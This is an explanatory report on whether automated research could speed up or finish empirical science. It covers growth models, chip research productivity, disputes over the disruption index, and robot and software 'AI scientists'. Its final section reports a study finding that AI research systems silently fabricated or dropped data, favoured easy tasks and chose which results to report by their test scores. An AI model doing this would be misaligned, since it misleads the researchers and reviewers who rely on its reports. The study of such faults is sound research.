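# Automated research, the pace of discovery, and whether empirical science could be largely completed

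## What it would mean for research to be automated and for science to be finished

Research automation means that machines do steps of scientific inquiry that people used to do. It ranges from a program that fits a curve to data to a system that picks a question, designs an experiment, runs it with a robot and revises its hypothesis based on the result. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the ambition to automate research to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Recent systems cover far more of the work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes software that links idea generation, coding, experiments, analysis and paper writing in one pipeline, although the output still needs scientific verification.

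Some people infer from this that science will speed up greatly. A few go further and infer that empirical science could one day be largely complete. Their reasoning, laid out in steps, is short:

1. Knowledge builds on knowledge. Each discovery supplies tools and ideas for others.
2. Machines are taking over the work of building knowledge.
3. So discovery will speed up.
4. So empirical science could become largely complete.

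Step 3 is open to doubt, since machines might take over the quick parts of research and leave the slow ones, or discoveries might get harder as fast as researchers improve. But the larger gap is between steps 3 and 4. Faster research would not finish science if there were always more important truths to find. To reach step 4, the argument needs a further premise, either that the number of important findable truths is limited or that the truths left after some point hardly matter. For example, nobody would call science incomplete because some of the world's pebbles had not been weighed. Even a science that had found everything findable would still be ignorant of some facts about the past, because they have left no trace.

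The conclusion concerns empirical science, whose claims people test by observation or experiment. Mathematics and logic are formal sciences, which establish claims by proof. This difference affects how much a fast machine can speed up research. A proof assistant, a program that checks each line of a proof, can confirm a theorem without a physical experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks such checkers as the strongest kind of verification, above software tests and physical experiments. An experiment needs materials and instruments, and it takes as long as the process being studied. King adds that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, however noisy the data.

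### Kinds of completeness

"Finished" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Completeness of laws means having the correct basic rules for some domain, even if no one can work out what follows from them, just as a person can know every rule of chess and still play badly.

A catalogue is complete when it records nearly every item of a given kind. It can still leave out how those items are related, as a telephone directory may list almost everyone in a town but doesn't show who calls whom or why.

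Completeness of explanation is far more demanding. It means being able to answer nearly every important empirical question about a domain, the way a very good mechanic can explain why an old car stalls on cold mornings and what would happen if the fan belt broke. Step 4 requires this kind of completeness, which neither a full set of laws nor a full catalogue provides.

Saturation is a lasting fall in the yield of important new findings even as effort and instruments keep improving. An observer could measure it, but it would be evidence of completeness, not proof. Similarly, if a fifth proofreader with better software than the first four finds only a stray comma, the text is probably almost free of errors, but all five may have missed the same kind of mistake.

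### The idea production function

Economists have an equation for the first three steps of the argument. They call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. R is research effort, measured in full-time human researchers or their machine equivalent. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much growth increases with effort. If λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of new knowledge. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) determines how existing knowledge affects the rate of growth.

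If φ is above 0, the term A^φ grows as A grows, and past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, as the microscope did for biologists. If φ is below 0, the term shrinks as A grows, and each discovery makes the next one harder. This may be because the easy discoveries have already been made, or because newcomers need longer to learn what their predecessors knew. Step 1 does not settle the sign of φ, because a discovery can depend on earlier ones and still take more work than they did.

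Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1). If λ = 1 and φ = −2, for example, the growth rate per researcher is δ · A^(−3), so doubling A cuts it by a factor of eight. Each researcher then adds a quarter as much new knowledge as before to a stock twice the size. Holding the growth rate steady would take eight times as many researchers.

Those values come from data. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), which builds a theory of growth on this equation, finds that US figures roughly fit φ = −2 if λ = 1. This is consistent with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured falling research productivity in several fields. Other economists assume a more optimistic value. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), for example, uses a form of the equation in which φ = 1, so a constant number of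 scientists produces constant percentage growth forever.

The A in such estimates, however, measures productivity rather than the number of truths discovered. For the whole American economy, it is the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. A discovery about distant galaxies may not change A, whereas Jones points out that a better allocation of workers among firms raises it even without innovation. So φ = −2 measures how hard it has become to raise productivity, not how much of nature remains unknown. There is also no agreed way to measure scientific progress itself, as the OECD's essay *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* acknowledges.

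In the simplest version, automation raises R in this equation. Jones works out a fuller version, in which machines take over a share α (alpha) of research tasks and the economy builds more machines as it grows. Writing β for 1 − φ, and n for the growth rate of the population, the long-run growth rate of A is n/(β − α). If α reaches β, the formula breaks down and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. Jones illustrates this with β = 2/3, where automating two-thirds of research tasks would be enough. With the American estimate of β = 3, α cannot reach β because it cannot exceed 1. Taking n as 1% a year, growth in A would rise from 0.33% a year with no automation to 0.5% with all research tasks automated. Growth would explode in that case only if machines also replaced people in making goods. Jones also points out a problem for any simple account of automation's effect, which is that computers,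 lasers and the internet have automated parts of research for a long time, yet American growth rates have not risen.

### A finite stock of findable facts

The equation puts no ceiling on A. When Jones adds one by assuming that the number of possible ideas is finite, the economy in the explosive case reaches the maximum in finite time. A toy model makes it easier to see how much depends on that assumption.

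Suppose a domain holds a fixed number of findable facts, and researchers find 1% of the remaining facts each year. After t years, the share of those facts still missing is e^(−0.01t), so researchers find half of them in about 69 years and 99% in about 460. If ten times the effort lets them find facts at ten times the rate, those times fall to about 7 and 46 years. The missing share never reaches zero in this model, so calling a field "largely complete" always requires a threshold.

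Increasing research effort tenfold may well speed up research by less than a factor of ten. With λ = 3/4, a value Bloom and colleagues use to check the robustness of their results, research speeds up by a factor of 5.6, and closing half the gap takes about 12 years. It takes even longer if the remaining facts are harder to find than the earlier ones.

All of this affects how soon automated research would finish science, but whether it can finish at all depends on the stock of findable questions. Suppose each discovery opens up, on average, k new findable questions. If k = 0.5, the total is still finite, and the gap closes at half the former speed. If k = 1, the gap never closes. If k is above 1, it widens, and ten times the effort makes it widen ten times as fast.

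In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two reasons why discoveries might get harder. One is the burden of knowledge, the years a person needs to learn what others have found. A machine that can absorb far more might escape it. The other is fishing out, where a field's stock of good ideas has been used up. They write that AI may help the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond."

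Others think the stock of undiscovered ideas is enormous. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, argue that growth could continue because the space left to search is vast. Jones (2023), in a set of lecture slides called *How I Work and Other Random Points*, notes that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. But most mixtures are dull or behave just as known chemistry predicts, so although a catalogue of mixtures would never be complete, the number of important truths remains open. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, argues from history that people keep discovering new areas as some older ones slow down. This is better evidence, but the early pattern would have looked the same if the stock of ideas were large but finite. Jones's slides present increasing returns, successive waves and running out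 of ideas as possible futures and leave open which will happen, which seems about right. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom's completion conjecture, that continued effort would eventually yield every important basic technological capability, concerns what people could do and not everything they could explain.

### The research cycle

In the argument's second step, "the work of building knowledge" covers several kinds of work. A research cycle consists of choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, testing it, interpreting the result and revising. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, heavy computation, demanding hardware requirements, and a goal that nobody can state precisely.

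Choosing a research question is hard to automate because the inputs are scattered and the goal is vague. Researchers draw on colleagues' opinions, the news and funding announcements, and what counts as important is partly a matter of values. A machine would need access to all of this and some standard for weighing it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which hypothesis to test.

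Forming a hypothesis is easier to automate, since a program can search a large space of candidates or connect papers that no single person has read together. In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining two bodies of literature, neither of which had noted the connection. According to King, a system is limited by the language in which it states its hypotheses. Inventing a new concept is much harder for a machine than recombining old ones.

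Testing a hypothesis involves designing an experiment and carrying it out. In designing one, the machine should pick an experiment whose possible outcomes have very different probabilities under the rival hypotheses, because a result that every hypothesis predicts doesn't help to choose between them. Algorithms do this well when they choose from a list of manipulations that people have drawn up. They do it less well when the underlying model is wrong, and Musslick and colleagues cite simulations in which choosing conditions at random worked better. The obstacle to automating the experiment itself is hardware. Recording from inside a living brain, for example, is harder to automate than most reasoning about the recordings. Experiments also take time, and if machines produce hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, a queue forms. This delay is the validation bottleneck.

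Besides doing the statistics, a system that interprets results has to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, and a real success from an apparent one. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later disputed its identification of what it had made. Results from software-only research can also be hard to check. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to repeat a run.

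Revising means changing the probability of each hypothesis based on the result and starting the next round with the new probabilities. According to the OECD essay, a robot scientist can repeat this until its resources run out or only one theory fits the evidence. It is much less clear what it would take to notice that every hypothesis on the list is wrong and to draw up a better list.

King grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much of the cycle they run without people. At level 3 a machine closes the loop from experiment to revised model within a question that people have set; at level 5 it finds important problems for itself. King's verdict in August 2026 was that no system yet had the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist. (The OECD essay also counts from 0 to 5 but puts closing the loop at level 4, so a bare number means little.)

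The effect of automating research depends as much on how the steps combine as on how many of them machines can do. Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as the product of four terms: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Doubling any one term doubles productivity, but productivity stays near zero if any term does. A step that holds productivity down in this way is a weak link, a necessary task that limits output however well the other steps go.

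The cases in this report bear on different parts of the argument. Computer chips show how quickly discovery gets harder in one field. The yeast robots and the AI Scientist, a program that writes machine-learning papers, test how much of the research cycle a machine can carry out. OpenAI's mathematics results of 2026 test what happens when checking an answer is quick, and new medicines test what happens when it takes years. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, tests whether a nearly complete catalogue also provides explanations. A forecast of a century's progress in ten years puts a number on the speed-up in step 3, and growth models in which the slowest tasks set the pace give reasons to expect a smaller one. Past announcements that physics was nearly finished test how well scientists can judge that an end is near. Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Wolfram disagree about the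 missing premise, that discovery has an end point.

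## Computer chips: rising research effort for the same rate of progress

For about half a century, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. This is the best-measured test of the argument's first step, because progress has a natural unit, the record is long, and the firms involved report their research spending. But chips are a technology rather than a science, so they show how hard it is to keep improving something, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to find things out.

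### Counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues treated the steady doubling as a constant flow of ideas, equal to growth of 35% a year. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. The measure differs from a headcount because it includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers on lower salaries.

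The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Research productivity, which here means the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

How far research productivity fell depends on whose spending is counted. Many of these firms also do work unrelated to chips. Even at Intel, semiconductors fell from 75% of patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, research productivity fell by a factor of only 8. With a broader measure, it fell by a factor of 26. Using Intel's spending alone, the factor was 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Missing the early spending of now-forgotten firms would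 be the error most likely to mislead, so the economists took care to include companies such as Fairchild. Help from other fields can't explain the fall, since advances in materials science that chip firms didn't pay for would make chip researchers look more productive.

Crops show a similar pattern. Yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort to raise them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk that summarises the results. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the whole US economy has also fallen, by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. If new product lines were making up for fewer improvements in old ones, as electricity followed steam, research productivity for the whole economy should have held steady.

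### What "harder" means

These figures show that the same percentage growth has become harder to sustain. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about three million, so the number of transistors each effective researcher adds to a chip per year rose by a factor of roughly 165,000 over that period. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues chose it because economists measure growth in living standards that way, but they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

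The idea production function from the previous section is consistent with both facts. With λ = 1, the chip figures imply that φ is about 0.8. So existing knowledge makes today's chip researchers more productive, but not by enough for a constant number of them to sustain constant percentage growth. The choice of what to measure can change even the sign of φ. The estimate for the American economy is φ = −2, largely because it measures progress by economy-wide productivity, which has grown far less than transistor counts.

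With φ = 0.8, a sudden increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose machines multiplied effort tenfold overnight, and effort then went back to growing by 6.8% a year. Chips would improve ten times as fast at first, but the rate would drift back towards 35% a year. In the long run, chips would be about 34 years ahead of the old schedule, because that is how long effort would otherwise have taken to grow tenfold. Permanently doubling the rate of chip improvement would require effort to keep growing twice as fast.

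### Why progress gets harder

The simplest explanation is fishing out, in which researchers use up the easy finds. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so quickly because effort rose so quickly, and engineers used up the easier improvements sooner. If so, productivity falls with each advance rather than with each year, and a large automated workforce would make it fall faster.

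A second explanation is the burden of knowledge. In support, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who co-wrote the chip study) found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing. But the extra years spent learning can explain only part of the decline. Starting five years later shortens a 40-year career by an eighth, far too little to account for a factor of 18. Narrower specialization and the effort of coordinating bigger teams might add a good deal to that loss, but Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Jones did not link age and team size to total output in the data.

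Parallel teams also duplicate each other's work. If λ is 3/4 instead of 1, chip research productivity falls by a factor of about 9 instead of 18, so duplication could account for a fair share of the fall. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when effort doubles within a year than when it grows over decades. Automation could raise effort very suddenly, which is a reason for caution about it.

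The opposite view is that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so the possibilities multiply as knowledge grows. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Fort and colleagues cite work on medicines which found that researchers discover fewer new molecular building blocks than before, but that new drugs combining known blocks make up for the decline.

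Researchers still have to find the good pairs. If the number of pairs quadruples while the share worth having falls to a quarter, they must search through four times as many candidates to find the same number of good pairs. Whether possibilities run out also depends on that share. A new idea can pair with each of the n ideas already known. If a share p of those pairs leads to an important finding, each discovery opens up p × n new questions. If p stays at one in a million, each discovery opens up more than one new question once there are more than a million known ideas, and from then on the field never runs out. A field that grows by combining ideas can be finished only if p keeps falling at least as fast as the number of ideas grows.

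Automation could relieve some of these problems. It looks most promising for the burden of knowledge, since developers can train a model once and copy it, whereas every human generation starts from nothing. The people who direct and check the machines would still have a lot to learn. Machines could reduce duplication by sharing a record of every attempt, including the failures, although a thousand copies of one model may all have the same idea. They could also predict which combinations are worth testing. But they can't replace the easy discoveries that have already been made. And chip engineers used ever faster computers throughout this period, so research effort rose 18-fold even with a good deal of automation.

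### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth. Fort and colleagues linked patents to census records of American private firms from 1977 to 2021, and separately examined how many patents firms get for their research spending and how much growth is associated with those patents.

Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Breakthrough patents per dollar, counting those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, rose sharply and then fell, but still ended above their starting level. Patents per dollar fell only among companies listed on the stock market, and much of the earlier research had used those companies.

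The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. From 1977 to 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that a firm's patents, size and age don't explain has declined since the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues think one possible cause is that firms now gain less from each other's ideas. Asterisk puts more of the blame on markets and gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't plant, so that yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

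This is a serious objection to the crop and whole-economy figures. It is weaker for chips, because a transistor count measures the engineering directly, regardless of changes in the firm's market share.

The two studies may also conflict less than their titles suggest. If inventors add 1,000 patents a year to a stock of 10,000, the stock grows by 10%. When it reaches 100,000, the same 1,000 patents add only 1%. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates concern the flow of patents and don't guarantee a rise in the growth rate of the stock. The studies conflict if each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume an idea does, but both can be right if each patent adds a fixed amount. The steady link between patents and sales is some evidence that patents haven't become trivial, though a firm whose sales are growing for other reasons may also patent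 more. Patent counts also miss the many ideas that are never patented.

### Have papers become less disruptive?

Another line of evidence comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive, with average scores falling by around 90%, as Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, recount. The score is called the CD index:

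CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors stop citing them. The maximum score is 1, and a paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores 0.2.

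A paper with no recorded references has B = 0 and R = 0, so a single later citation gives it a perfect score. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers with a perfect score in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the published histograms, but they were still in the averages. Without them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank substantially. They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that databases listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. If they are right, the average fell mostly because record-keeping improved.

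Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains after the correction. When they excluded all papers that lack references, average disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In the critics' own statistical model, the score fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also pointed out that Holst and colleagues had sampled their 100 papers from a different database, SciSciNet. Of the 48 sampled papers that also appeared in Web of Science, which the original study used, 45 had their references properly recorded there. The critics' data also included 456 *For Dummies* guides.

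Longer reference lists also distort the index. They make a later paper more likely to cite at least one of any earlier paper's references, which raises R and pushes scores towards zero. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that anything that rises over time will therefore appear to be correlated with falling disruption. An early version of Park and his co-authors' study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), adjusted for this and still found a decline. But The Economist reported in August 2026 that a later reanalysis by Alexander Petersen and colleagues suggested disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

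Both sides published again in *Nature* that month. In their title, the critics now claim only that database errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their work, still says that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, according to VUB, his university in Brussels. He adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. In October, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) described the dispute as not yet fully resolved.

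*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. They provide less independent support than 105 separate studies would, because many share an index and a database, and the original three authors helped compile the list. The studies that don't rely on citation data are more persuasive. One, based on the text of American patents, found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Some decline probably happened, but the 90% figure is not a reliable measure of it.

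One of the listed studies bears more directly on whether discoveries are running out. In that study, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. As with chips, far more work went into a steady output.

### Nearly finished, or only harder?

Falling research productivity is to be expected both in a field that is nearly complete and in an unlimited field whose problems keep getting harder. Suppose a field produces the same number of important findings every year, and the effort per finding has risen 18-fold over 43 years. If the stock of findings is fixed and effort per finding is inversely proportional to the stock remaining, about 6% of the stock at the start of that period is left, and it will be gone in less than three years. If the stock is unlimited and each finding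 takes about 7% more effort every year, the field is no nearer completion.

The timing of the rise in effort per finding would help to distinguish the finite field from the unlimited one. In the finite field, effort per finding less than doubles in the first half of the period, then rises more than ninefold in the second. In the unlimited field, it rises about fourfold in each half. Figures for the American economy match neither pattern. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that research productivity fell by a factor of about 4.7 between the 1960s and the 1980s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. This slowing decline does not suggest that the stock of findings is about to run out, although the productivity slump of the 1970s and the computer boom of the 1990s distort the comparison.

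Overlap between independent searches would be better evidence of how complete a field is. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Similarly, if one team makes 100 findings and another makes 80, and 40 findings appear in both sets, the first team has probably found about half of what there is to find, and the total is around 200. But teams read the same papers and look in the same places, which increases the overlap and makes a field look more finished than it is. Copies of a single AI model would probably overlap even more.

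Another test is whether new instruments and methods lead to bursts of important findings. They should if researchers have merely exhausted an old method, but not if the field is nearly complete. Fort and colleagues connect the surge in breakthrough patents to personal computers and the internet, and Wu and colleagues list studies that found rising disruption in AI research after 2014 and in fetal surgery. These bursts are evidence against science being nearly complete, but they don't rule out that it could be completed eventually. *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find* (2017), by the economists behind the chip study, says that new concepts "have not been depleted" and that finding them has become more expensive.

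Even a complete halt to Moore's Law would not show whether the underlying science was complete. A transistor can't be smaller than an atom, so engineers may run out of ways to fit more transistors on a chip while much about the materials remains unexplained. Engineers can also change their goals, and chip designers had already begun to focus less on speed and more on saving energy.

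## The yeast robots and the AI Scientist: machines that carry out a whole research project

Chip engineers automated many separate tasks while people ran the projects. Other researchers have built machines that carry out a whole project, from hypothesis to result. Some of these machines are laboratory robots, starting with a yeast-genetics machine called Adam. Others run every experiment as a computer program, which is quick and cheap. How much such machines add to research effort depends on which steps of the research cycle they actually take over and how many of their results are both true and new.

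### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Ross King's team built the robot Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Adam was the size of a small van and had incubators, pipettes, three robot arms and a freezer full of yeast strains. According to *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist* (Yong, 2009), it could run more than 1,000 experiments a day.

People chose Adam's task, which was to find the genes for orphan enzymes in yeast. An enzyme is an orphan when biologists know of a chemical reaction it must speed up but haven't found the gene that carries the instructions for making it.

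To form hypotheses about each orphan enzyme, Adam's software looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other species, then searched the yeast genome for similar ones. To test a candidate, Adam grew yeast that lacked the gene alongside normal yeast, with and without chemicals involved in the enzyme's reaction. If the gene coded for the enzyme, the chemicals should affect the two strains differently. Statistical software compared the growth curves, and the cycle could start again.

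People did a good deal of work before and after this. According to the University of Cambridge, two biologists there helped build the model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from, and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. A technician supplied materials and removed waste. Because growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, King's team purified some of the proteins and checked by hand that they sped up the right reaction.

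Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. The experiments supported 12 hypotheses for which there had been no earlier evidence. Another six already had strong support in the literature, and Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. King's team used these six to check the method, since the software had picked genes that people had identified independently. Of the last two hypotheses, one may have been a mistake and the evidence for the other was inconclusive.

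The best-known result concerns an enzyme that yeast uses to make lysine, an amino acid. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s. Adam proposed three genes for it, and researchers confirmed all three by hand, although the literature already supported one. King says people had missed the other two because yeast has duplicate copies of many genes, with overlapping roles that are hard to distinguish.

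Yong mentions the objection that the answers were already hidden in the information people had given the machine. This is partly right, because Adam could only name genes from a list it already had, but it still had to find out which gene was the right one. The objection works better as a criticism of Adam's narrow range, since it could not design a new kind of experiment or recognize that an odd result might be the start of something bigger. King called its discoveries modest, though not trivial.

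### Eve, rebuilt with language models

King's second robot, Eve, was originally built to find drugs. His team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since added large language models and automated reasoning to it (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

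Eve's 1,933 hypotheses came from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A logic program searched the database for patterns, such as a group of mutant strains that all tolerate lithium badly. A statistical model then linked each pattern to the levels of amino acids in those strains. For example, if the strains that tolerate lithium badly also contain little arginine, feeding yeast arginine might help it survive lithium.

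The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, designed the experiments. One copy wrote several plans for testing a hypothesis, a second chose the best one, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared samples for a mass spectrometer, which measured the chemicals inside the cells. Each experiment included a control, usually another amino acid that the statistical model predicted would make no difference.

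Brunnsåker and colleagues report on nine hypotheses. The clearest success was the prediction that arginine would make caffeine more toxic to yeast. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53%, and each extra millimole per litre of arginine cut it by a further 19%, a stronger effect than the control had. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, also as predicted, but the level of glutamate inside the cells didn't rise, so something else was probably responsible. Eve predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to very sugary water, but lysine strongly protected it. Arginine did little against lithium.

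Eve also revised a hypothesis. A model fitted to the results of an earlier experiment with formic acid ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted survival. The software chose the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate, and predicted that it would protect yeast from the acid. It gave partial protection, about 7% per unit, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the compound and the acid are each highly toxic to yeast on their own. The ninth hypothesis needed no new experiment because the database already held results that contradicted it.

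Only one of the nine predictions, the one about arginine and caffeine, was therefore fully confirmed. The predictions for glutamate and aminoadipate got the direction of the effect on growth right, but the level of the added compound inside the cells didn't rise as expected. Eve tested seven predictions before it revised anything. Five of those tests found a significant interaction between the amino acid and the stress, and in two of the five the effect went in the predicted direction, which is about what chance would give. The interactions are still worth knowing about, and several seem to be new, but only a comparison with randomly chosen pairs of chemicals could show that the hypotheses were better than guesses.

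People still did menial work, such as preparing stock solutions and reference samples, carrying plates between some of the machines, and moving files between computers that weren't on the same network. They also reviewed every plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that better robots and a better laboratory layout could remove the carrying, and that software could take over the safety review, although such software is less developed. A harder limit is that the hypotheses all took one simple form, which people had chosen. When the team tried combinations of several conditions, the language models sometimes mixed up the direction of an effect. King told Wik that people remain essential for setting priorities, judging the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics.

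Growing the yeast also takes about 20 hours per hypothesis, so testing all 1,933 hypotheses one after another would take about four and a half years, even if the samples needed no processing. This is a small example of the validation bottleneck, and doubling the number of robots would only halve the time.

Experiments on people can be quicker if they take place online. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes *Auto-Psych*, a system built at Stanford that recruits volunteers through a website, chooses the questions that best separate rival theories, and writes new theories when the old ones fit badly. The psychologists supplied the topics, the template for the experiment and the theories to start from. One topic was why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. After 23,104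 judgements by 359 people, each of three separate runs had found a theory that predicted the answers better than those from the literature. But the best of the new theories has 17 adjustable numbers for the group and six more for each participant, whereas the most complicated of the older theories has seven in all. Much of that complexity improves the fit, but the theory's explanation is harder to see than its predictions.

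### The AI Scientist

The computational line avoids hands altogether. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners that does research in machine learning and writes it up. (It therefore automates a little of the research that produces systems like itself.)

A person gives the AI Scientist a broad topic. The system proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan, and drops any that are too similar to papers it finds in a literature search. It then writes and runs the code for the experiments. In the more ambitious version, it keeps a branching record of attempts. It repairs the attempts that crash, improves the ones that look promising, and carries the best one forward from a first prototype to the main experiments. It then tests which parts of the method matter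 by removing them one at a time. Finally, it draws the graphs, writes the paper and adds citations. The process takes from several hours to more than 15.

The AI Scientist is also cheap to run. In 2024 Sakana AI estimated that an earlier version cost about $15 per paper. The cost per useful paper is higher, because some papers aren't worth reading and someone has to find the ones that are.

For the main test, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-generated, but not which. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the code worked and that the idea suited the workshop, but they changed nothing in the papers. Only one paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance, receiving 6, 7 and 6. The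 organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned.

A machine-written paper passing blind review was a milestone, but the bar was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One acceptance in three is below the workshop's usual rate, although with so few papers that could easily be chance. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked.

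To judge more papers than people could read, the team built an automated reviewer and compared it with an experiment in which two human committees reviewed the same conference papers. Balanced accuracy was 66% for both, but they made opposite kinds of errors. On recent papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. For the human committees, the figures were reversed, at 17% and 52%. If 30 papers in 100 deserve acceptance, then at those rates the automated reviewer would accept about 61 papers, 36 of them by mistake, while a human committee would accept about 26, 12 of them by mistake. A journal with too many submissions would much prefer a reviewer that makes the human committees' kind of error.

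One of the team's more hopeful findings is that newer language models produce better papers. The trend is statistically strong, and it is plausible even though the scores come from the lenient reviewer. The newest models Lu and colleagues name date from 2025, and better ones have come out since.

Lu and colleagues list common faults of the system that a careful reader can catch, including naive ideas, code that doesn't implement the stated method, and invented or inaccurate citations. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for faults that a reader can't catch. They tested version 2 of the AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which they invented so that the answers couldn't be in either system's training data.

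Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist both sometimes made up extra data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper, though neither looked at the test answers during training. When choosing which versions of the puzzle to report on, Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, while the AI Scientist favoured easy ones if it could see the best previous scores.

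The most serious fault was how the systems chose which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five candidate projects, then reversed the order of the final test scores and left everything else the same. The systems' choices shifted towards the projects that now had the best test scores. Human researchers make the same mistake when they run many analyses and publish the best one. If five useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look good and end up in the paper.

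Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditing program could detect such faults. When it saw only the finished papers, its accuracy was 53.7%, barely better than chance. With the full logs and code, its accuracy rose to 81.5%. A human expert might do better from the paper alone, but the paper leaves out much of the evidence. Ding and colleagues found that most research systems don't come with the records an outsider would need to check their work.

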